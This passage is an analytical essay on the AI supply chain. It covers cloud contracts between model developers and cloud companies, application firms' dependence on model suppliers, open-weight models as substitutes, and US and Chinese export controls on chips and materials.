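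The April 2026 terms followed a dispute over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. In February, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Microsoft considered suing both companies for infringing its exclusivity. OpenAI (2026) announced the settlement on 27 April. It can now sell all its products on any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032.

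Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes a trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling the models. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*, but only until 2030 and only up to a fixed total, which OpenAI did not publish. Like the computer maker's price cap, this limit saves money only if sales are very large. If it were $40 billion and OpenAI earned $300 billion over the period, OpenAI would save $20 billion.

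Microsoft repeatedly gave up control in return for money or purchase promises, and it now depends heavily on OpenAI, its former exclusive partner. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (GeekWire, 2026). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. At the end of June, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, a quarter of the $24.1 billion Microsoft had earned from it over the year, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Microsoft has been trying to reduce this dependence, and in June it introduced its own advanced models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency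 With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic never committed to using only one cloud. Its models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and it spent years building software that assigns work among these chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses this software to cut costs and depend less on any one supplier.

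To have several suppliers, Anthropic has made very large spending commitments. The table draws on two readings of its prospectus. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the version of 26 October, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) covers the amended version from a week later. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, rents out Nvidia GPUs.

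| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

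Google's minimum rose by almost $7 billion between the two versions. Anthropic's total commitments came to $895.4 billion in the second version, more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Some run for up to 20 years. About $213.8 billion of the total either depends on conditions, such as suppliers obtaining financing, or covers deals that one side can end.

Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent on computing at an annual rate of about $39 billion. Like any cloud customer with a spending commitment, Anthropic saves nothing by moving work to a rival if that takes it below a minimum. Having three suppliers protects it from a breakdown at one of them, but gives it much less power to bargain over spending it has already committed.

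In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short. They may also learn enough from Anthropic's orders to plan against it. But they own shares in Anthropic and buy its models, so it is hard to treat them simply as rivals.

To depend less on cloud companies, Anthropic has set up a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases dedicated equipment. It has committed to $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Apple made a similar move when it began designing its own chips after the iPhone had succeeded. But Anthropic is still leasing, and Broadcom is financing part of the rent, so Anthropic is replacing some of its dependence on cloud companies with dependence on a chip company and its lenders.

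### Who pays if the forecast is wrong

A long contract protects the supplier if demand is lower than expected, because the developer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. With a short contract, the developer can stop paying, but if demand surges it is left without capacity or has to pay very high prices for it.

Suppose a unit of computing costs $1 under a long contract, whether or not it is used, and $1.60 at short notice. Committing in advance is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the unit is above 62.5% (1 ÷ 1.60). If nobody has capacity to rent at short notice, the developer loses sales. Forlini reports that Anthropic earned a little over $2 for every $1 it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that average, a missing unit loses the developer about $2 in sales, so committing is worthwhile if the chance of needing the unit is above 50%. The $1 includes computing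 for research, so each missing unit of capacity for serving customers would lose more sales and justify committing at lower odds. A developer that reasons this way will often promise to buy more than it expects to need, which is the opposite of what IBM did with its official forecast.

Anthropic still ran short of computing in 2026. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of it under short-term contracts, about half its computing bill, at significantly higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that computing cost 58% of revenue that quarter, up from 48% in the previous one. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It has not disclosed the premium it paid for short-term computing, but a 13% premium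 would have cost about as much as the whole loss.

The same quarter was also the closest Anthropic came to having disappointing demand in 2026. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion, less than the $6.8 billion it had added in the second quarter, so quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competing models. The minimum payments did not shrink, and at the end of September Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, slightly more than its revenue over that year would be if it stopped growing.

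Anthropic could survive such a year. It had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, and it then raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shareholders would lose heavily before its suppliers lost anything. This is a mild test, though, because demand was still growing quickly. As Zinner notes, a minimum gives a supplier a right to payment but cannot guarantee that the customer will have the money, so in a real slump the long contracts would be worth only what the developer could pay.

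Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service. By October, Anthropic had promised cloud companies at least $475 billion, about 44 times as much. It is now offering discounts to customers that accept fixed minimums, to shift some of the risk to them.

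*The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, an earlier essay by the investor David Cahn, describes the cloud companies as carrying this risk. They ordered chips far ahead, signed 15- to 20-year leases on data centres and funded the developers, whose customers could leave at any time. Customers can still leave almost as freely, but the 2026 contracts have moved much of the risk from the cloud companies to the developers and their shareholders.

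SpaceXAI's contract with Anthropic divides the risk differently, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. SpaceXAI could lose a very large customer if demand falls, and Anthropic could lose the capacity to a customer who pays more if demand rises. SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, got 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one unnamed buyer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could lose part of this capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May, while nearly all the spending on its conditional deals comes after September. Some of those deals may never deliver. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda can't secure its lease.

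### Suppliers that are also investors

When a supplier invests in its own customer, some of the money comes back as sales. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all renting the cloud company's servers. If supplying them costs $6 billion, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales and a $4 billion profit. In effect, it has swapped computing that cost it $6 billion for shares in the developer. That may be a good trade, but the sales don't show that anyone outside the two companies wants the product.

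The US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), used its legal powers to demand documents about three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published in January 2025, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes, shares of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. Staff warned that the deals could leave other developers short of computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for the partner developers to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors could not get. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

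Nearly two years later, exclusivity has mostly gone, but investment and spending remain tied. Anthropic's prospectus also confirms the worry about information. Amazon bought $5.0 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, each released when the companies reach a computing capacity target. Google bought about $10.0 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, on conditions that include other companies' computing contracts and Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion in November 2025 alongside Anthropic's first $30 billion Azure commitment, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

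Even if the two companies pay out all of this, it would cover about 18% of Amazon's minimum and 25% of Google's. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI would cover 36% of the $138 billion of contracts between them. Most of the money therefore has to come from customers and other investors. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and computing cost 55% of that, compared with about twice its revenue a year earlier. Circular finance seems to have mattered more in getting Anthropic started than it does now.

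When a cloud company owns shares in the developers it supplies, its losses are more concentrated. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from the rising value of its Anthropic shares. If demand for AI fell sharply, Amazon could lose that gain just as its largest developer customers struggled to pay for their capacity. Microsoft is also both supplier and shareholder. It is one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders, and it received close to half of the $34 billion in costs reported in OpenAI's accounts.

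### What a map of the industry adds

The FTC's staff could read the private contracts behind three partnerships. Cen and colleagues had only public documents, but these cover about 9,700 organisations, so their map gives a better idea of how typical the companies in those partnerships are. They first drop organisations that appear only once or twice and merge repeated reports, which leaves 4,520.

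The most connected companies are Google, with 1,345 established ties, Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981), Anthropic (771) and Amazon (522). In the supply of goods and services alone, OpenAI has 311 ties and Microsoft 331, so the developer is almost as connected as its cloud supplier. But these figures don't reflect the size of each tie. Google's $121.3 billion contract with Anthropic may count the same as a small software licence, so the totals don't show which partner needs the other more.

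Another measure ranks organisations by how far upstream they are. The chipmaker TSMC and several firms that rent out computing rank near the top, while governments and large business customers rank near the bottom. When Cen and colleagues look only at the supply of models, Amazon ranks above Anthropic, probably because Amazon passes on models from many developers to its cloud customers.

They also grouped organisations that share many of the same partners. OpenAI and Microsoft were in one group with AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, Anthropic was in another with Amazon, and Google headed a third. The old pairings are still visible even though OpenAI and Anthropic now buy from several clouds. However, the data go back to 2022 and so include years when the pairings were tighter.

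According to Cen and colleagues, an investment loop may simply show that an industry can support itself, or it may inflate the companies' market value and weaken competition. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had the most investment ties, and the network of investments contained loops. The amounts invested are less certain. In February 2026, one news report said Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and another said it was close to investing about $20 billion.

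About 80% of the relationships, counted by month, rest on a single document. The searches were run in English from San Francisco and mostly couldn't reach pages behind paywalls. The extraction itself seems reliable, since Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. For four of the other five, they could no longer check the sources.

Cen and colleagues conclude that the industry is becoming more concentrated, but their evidence is mixed. The best-connected tenth of organisations holds a growing share of all ties, which can happen simply because many newcomers arrive with one tie each. The number of equal-sized organisations that would give the same concentration index has also risen, which normally means concentration has fallen.

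### Which way control runs

Cloud companies and model developers have power over each other, and the balance depends mostly on how scarce computing capacity is. While it is scarce, cloud companies can require minimum payments for up to ten years and decide who gets new capacity first. Developers have leverage because only a few customers can fill data centres this large, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all want their business.

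OpenAI's history is the best evidence that a developer can regain control it signed away. IBM never regained control of the PC's operating system, because thousands of outsiders had written programs that ran on Microsoft's software. OpenAI's outside developers wrote their programs for OpenAI's own models, and people wanted ChatGPT regardless of which servers it ran on. Microsoft's control rested on a contract, which could expire or change. OpenAI still faced the usual obstacles to leaving a cloud, but it could add new suppliers as it grew without moving its existing work.

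Microsoft came closest to control in the strict sense. Until its exclusivity ended in April 2026, any company that wanted OpenAI's models through a cloud's API had to use Azure, so Microsoft could decide whether rival clouds offered them. Amazon and Google have large claims on Anthropic's money, but their competitors also sell Anthropic's models.

Smaller developers are in a much weaker position. A start-up that needs 5,000 accelerators for three months can't offer a cloud company a $100 billion order, a valuable stake or a model that the cloud company's customers demand. It has to rent what the largest developers haven't reserved, which is the danger the FTC's staff pointed to. OpenAI's renegotiations and Anthropic's long list of suppliers don't make that easier.

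## AI models as a bought-in component

An application company that builds its product on GPT or Claude buys the product's most important part from a supplier, as PC makers bought their operating system from Microsoft. The company's program sends each request over the internet to the supplier's model, and the company pays according to how much text the model reads and writes. Hardly any application company could train a comparable model from scratch.

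Model developers sell products directly to the application companies' customers, whereas Microsoft did not make PCs in the 1980s and 1990s. Application companies may therefore be more like Lotus than Compaq. Lotus's spreadsheet, 1-2-3, ran on Microsoft's operating system and lost most of its market to Microsoft's own Excel. Model developers and application companies have clashed most openly over coding tools.

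### Coding tools that lost a supplier

Windsurf makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf. Windsurf had always been willing to pay, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought it. Windsurf could get some Claude capacity from other hosting companies, but not enough. It stopped offering the models directly to free users and cut its charge for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

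Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and by 16 July paying users had direct access to Claude again. The timing suggests that Windsurf's ownership mattered more to Anthropic than capacity.

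Cursor, a rival editor, lets programmers choose among several developers' models. SpaceX, which owns the model developer SpaceXAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, and said it would provide no new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not trust Elon Musk's companies to respect its terms, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had broken them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop supplying Cursor, because it sells its own coding tool, Codex.

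A change-of-ownership clause probably looks harmless to a start-up signing its first large supply contract. It did not affect Cursor until somebody offered $60 billion for the company. The law gives customers little help. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe's switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops supplying them.

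Neither developer seems to have been trying to get a higher price, so these were not hold-ups in the usual sense. Microsoft's punishment of IBM for promoting OS/2 is a closer match, but IBM could not get Windows anywhere else, whereas Windsurf still had Gemini and Cursor had already released Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI in July.

A developer can also withdraw a model unwillingly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

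### Competing with the supplier

A developer can hurt an application company without refusing to supply it. Suppose a programmer's monthly use of a model costs the developer $100 in computing, and the developer charges application companies $200 for it. The developer can sell its own coding tool for $150 a month and still have $50 left after computing costs. An application company that matches that price loses $50 per programmer before paying its staff.

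Cursor believes the gap is far wider. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, it estimates that a $200-a-month subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can use about $5,000 of computing. That figure describes a very heavy user, and it deserves some suspicion because Cursor competes with Claude Code and can't see Anthropic's costs. According to the same report, Cursor was losing money on consumer subscriptions and depended on its business contracts.

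When Cursor raised its prices, some of its business customers moved to Claude Code. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that others moved instead to open-source harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a programmer's files and tools. The largest reported saving was 97%.

Cursor also trained its own model, Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training. The team started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot. They chose it after testing candidate models on their knowledge of programming and their ability to predict Cursor's own code and keep track of a program's state. They trained it further on a large body of code, then had it attempt coding tasks in a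 copy of the Cursor editor and rewarded good solutions.

Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public coding tests. Cursor called these scores comparable to those of the best systems of the time. It ran the tests in its own harness, so they measure the model and harness together. Its customers probably care about that combined performance, but it makes the comparison with other developers' models less exact.

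According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed the Kimi base only after users spotted references to it, and an executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. Cursor therefore had to pay for the other three-quarters.

Few application companies have enough users to justify training a specialised model. Suppose training one costs $40 million and saves $20 per user each month. The company needs about 167,000 users to break even if the model stays competitive for a year, or about 333,000 if it has to be replaced after six months. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi base as the previous version, which presumably saved it some of the cost.

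### Apple's choice of Gemini

Apple had far more bargaining power than Cursor when it chose a model. On 12 January 2026 it announced a multi-year deal to base the next Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Siri and other AI features, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In their joint statement, Google (2026), the companies say that Apple evaluated the options and judged Google's technology the most capable foundation. Apple had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2026), which cites a source saying that the deal is not exclusive.

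Google's AI models are a small expense for Apple. Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for them, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), though neither company has confirmed the figure. Apple makes roughly 220 million iPhones a year, an estimate based on the quarter of them that it assembles in India, so the models would cost about $4.50 a phone. Google, in turn, already pays Apple a share of its search revenue from iPhones.

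Apple kept the parts that its customers and app developers use. Its AI features still run on its own devices and, for requests too large for a phone, on its own Private Cloud Compute servers. The features carry Apple's name, and people reach them through Siri. Apple could therefore replace Gemini later without asking anyone to rewrite an app, just as it replaced Samsung's processors.

Whether Apple could do so quickly depends on the contract's terms. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* notes that the companies disclosed neither financial nor technical details. The most important term is probably whether Apple may keep using models it has built from Gemini after the contract ends, which would work like the computer maker's buy-out right. Without that right, Apple would need a replacement ready by the day the deal expires.

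The deal also lets Google supply Apple's competitors, and Google already pays Samsung to promote Gemini. But people choose iPhones for many reasons other than the model behind Siri, so Google gains much less from supplying everyone than Microsoft did with DOS.

### What ties users to a model

Connecting a program to a different model can take a few minutes. Many companies accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a programmer often needs to change only the address, the account key and the model's name. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried Moonshot's newest model on the day it was released, using a general-purpose tool that works with any service that accepts this format. PC makers, by contrast, waited until 1988 for DR-DOS, Digital Research's copy of DOS.

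Getting equally good results from another model takes longer. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what users build up around a model: prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and the steps their agents follow. Instructions that work reliably with one model may work poorly with another. Memory, the record of past work and preferences that an assistant keeps, may be the hardest to move because the provider usually stores it.

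Suppose a company uses AI for 200 tasks, and rechecking each with a new model takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. Switching models would cost $400,000. A company that spends $2 million a year on models would recover this in under five months by switching to one at half the price, while a company that spends $100,000 a year would need eight years.

However, a company has to repeat much of this work even if it stays with the same supplier. Microsoft kept old programs running on new versions of Windows, whereas an AI developer's next model can respond differently to the same prompt. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Claude Fable went from version 5 to 5.2 in the six months to December 2026. A company that retests its prompts for each new Claude model could test a rival's model at the same time with only a little more work.

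The bigger difference is that programs written for DOS made it more useful to every PC buyer, whereas one company's prompts don't make a model more useful to others. A law firm's instructions for Claude, for example, don't help a hospital. Each company has its own switching costs, but these don't tie a newcomer to the model that others use.

Nobody seems to have measured how often companies switch AI models the way the CMA measured cloud switching, so the evidence is indirect. Traffic on OpenRouter is spread widely enough to give a concentration index of about 1,150, but its users have chosen a service that makes switching easy. The move from Cursor to Claude Code shows that some businesses will change a whole coding tool over price, but it doesn't show how many keep the one they have.

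### Open-weight models as a way out

An open-weight model works somewhat like a licence for a second source. If the developer raises its price or stops selling, another company can run the same model. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. It had promised to release the weights within ten days of launch, which would let other companies with spare capacity serve the customers it couldn't.

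These models' value as substitutes depends partly on how far they trail the best closed ones. Raschka measures this gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

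Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Questions from public tests tend to leak into training data, which Cursor's researchers also complain about, so three months probably understates how far behind open models are.

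An older or weaker model is often good enough. At list prices, ignoring discounts for repeated text, a job that reads 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and writes 1 million costs $60 on Claude Opus 5.5 and $30 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. It costs $7.50 on Composer 2.5, according to the prices in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A company that sorts invoices has no reason to pay for the best model available, but the maker of a coding tool may have to if its users compare models every week.

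Companies that use open-weight models still need hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, far too many for an office computer, and Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's chips. A company that switches from a closed developer to an open model depends more on cloud companies and chipmakers, although it can choose among several hosts. Moonshot could also keep its next model closed.

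For American companies, politics may be the greater obstacle. In April 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, over their use of Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, acknowledging that American firms may choose such models because they are capable, cheaper and easy to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The committees have not banned the models, but a company with cautious customers might avoid them anyway. By Raschka's measure the best American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so ruling out Chinese models roughly doubles the lag.

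Amazon has its own reason to give a model away. Customers need computing to run models, so cheap models help Amazon rent out more of it, much as free Android helped Google sell advertising.

### How the conditions for capture apply

Only one of the five conditions for losing control to a supplier clearly applies to model developers, which are free to sell the same model to all of an application company's rivals. Prompts and tools are only loosely tied to a particular model. Several developers sell close substitutes, and a large customer can train its own replacement, as Cursor did, or at least keep the option open, as Apple has.

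Application companies are most exposed when users choose a product for the model inside it. Windsurf had told Anthropic that it wanted to keep recommending Claude to its users, and it couldn't find enough capacity elsewhere to meet their demand, although its 2025 statement said that "the magic is in the product". The model matters much more to people choosing a coding tool than to people choosing Siri, so coding tools are a poor guide to how model developers can treat application companies in general.

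Developers therefore have considerable power over individual customers, but less than Microsoft had over PC makers as a group. If one developer imposed terms as harsh as the per-processor licence, most application companies could switch to another. They lose that protection when all the developers want the same terms. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to train a competing model, and it notes that xAI's terms are similar. An application company that wants to train a replacement on its supplier's answers may find the same clause wherever it buys a closed model.

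## Which layers of AI governments can control, and for how long

When OpenAI told Cursor it would stop supplying models, Cursor could turn to other suppliers. A government that wants to deny people AI, or attach conditions to its use, needs to control a layer that those people can't get elsewhere.

Governments seldom own these layers. The United States can deny advanced chips to China because Nvidia has few rivals and must obey American law. A government's power over a layer therefore depends on its supplier continuing to have few rivals and to be subject to that government's laws.

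### What makes a layer usable

The best-known answer comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that Akimitsu draws on. They give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

- **Detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.
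- **Excludable.** Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop particular people from getting them.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and calculate how much work they can do.
- **Concentrated.** Very few companies make the chips and the machines behind them, so a government has few companies to deal with.

Data and training methods are hard for governments to control, since anyone can copy a file or read a paper. Models are also hard to trace. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that developers increasingly use one model's answers to train another, and that an answer carries no reliable mark of the model it came from.

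Because computing can be measured, the European Union's AI Act uses it to identify models that need stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. An Nvidia H200 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If it manages 40% of that in practice, reaching the threshold takes about 3,200 chips running for 90 days. That is no longer a large number of chips, but a company still can't easily use that many in secret.

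*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains how a state can use such a position against other countries. Many global networks run through a few central points, and a state with legal authority over one of them can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). The United States has used both on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American officials searched its records for terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

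Restricting chip sales is a good way for governments to cut people off from AI but a poor way to monitor them, because the seller usually loses track of a chip after delivery. A cloud company keeps the chips and deals with its customers every day, so a government can use it both to monitor customers and to cut them off.

| Layer | Who holds the lever | What they can see | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
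| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, United States | Each machine sold and its destination | Machines already delivered, Chinese toolmakers |
| Gallium | China | Export licence applications | Recovery from alumina plants elsewhere |
| AI chips | United States | Sales, but little after delivery | Smuggling, rented chips abroad, lobbying, Chinese chips |
| Cloud | United States, and the country where the data centre stands | Customers and how much they rent | Shell companies, data centres without American chips |
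| Models | United States, China, and the EU within its own market | Test results and documents | Open-weight models, developers in other countries |

### Chipmaking equipment and gallium

ASML's EUV machines are the hardest part of the AI stack to replace, and the Dutch government decides where ASML may send them. The Dutch stopped EUV exports to China before the first American rules on AI chips. The United States also claims authority over many foreign machines through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, widened that rule in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

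American control over tools also reaches companies from friendly countries. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, which also make memory chips in China, used to have standing permission to send American tools to their plants there. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that they now hold annual licences. The United States can therefore reconsider its terms every year, and these companies, two of the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, have to plan for that.

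These controls will probably outlast the others, because to replace the machines a Chinese company would have to build one that only one company has managed to sell. But controls on new machines don't affect those already in Chinese factories, which can keep making chips as long as their owners can maintain them.

China can also restrict materials further up the supply chain. According to Akimitsu, China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

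Gallium is much easier to replace than an EUV machine. It is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, though they would only need to add equipment to do so. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production.

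Low Chinese prices are the obstacle to producing gallium elsewhere. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped production when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and a new producer would run the same risk. A Chinese export ban removes that competition only while it lasts, and China could lift the ban once Western plants opened and undercut them. China's power over gallium might therefore last only a few years if somebody guaranteed new producers a price, but much longer if nobody did.

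### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened it a year later. The law firm King & Spalding (2025) lists the rules issued after that, up to January 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China |
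| October 2023 | Wider limits, which also cover companies abroad with Chinese parents |
| December 2024 | Tighter limits on chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licensing of chips worldwide, and of some models' weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China |
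| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for chips to five more countries |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed chip sales to China that it had previously presumed it would refuse. The change covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, which are less powerful than Nvidia's newest. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits it to chips already on sale in the United States. Sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Chinese sales of a chip can't exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

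The easier treatment applies only to chips shipped from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will refuse the same chips shipped from anywhere else (Covington, 2026). A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China. A presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips meant for foreign customers, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). If ByteDance had gone ahead with its plan to buy $14 billion of Nvidia chips in 2026, the tariff could have brought in up to $3.5 billion. This gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its own security officials might prefer to block.

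Smuggling is the most obvious way around the controls. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that in December 2025 prosecutors unsealed a case in which investigators had seized $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, enough to train a large model. The total smuggled could be many times higher, because seizures include only the chips investigators caught. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that in November 2026 House Democrats asked for records of a separate investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

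Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that such purchases have needed a licence since 2023. The need for a reminder after more than two years suggests that sellers were either confused by the rule or ignoring it.

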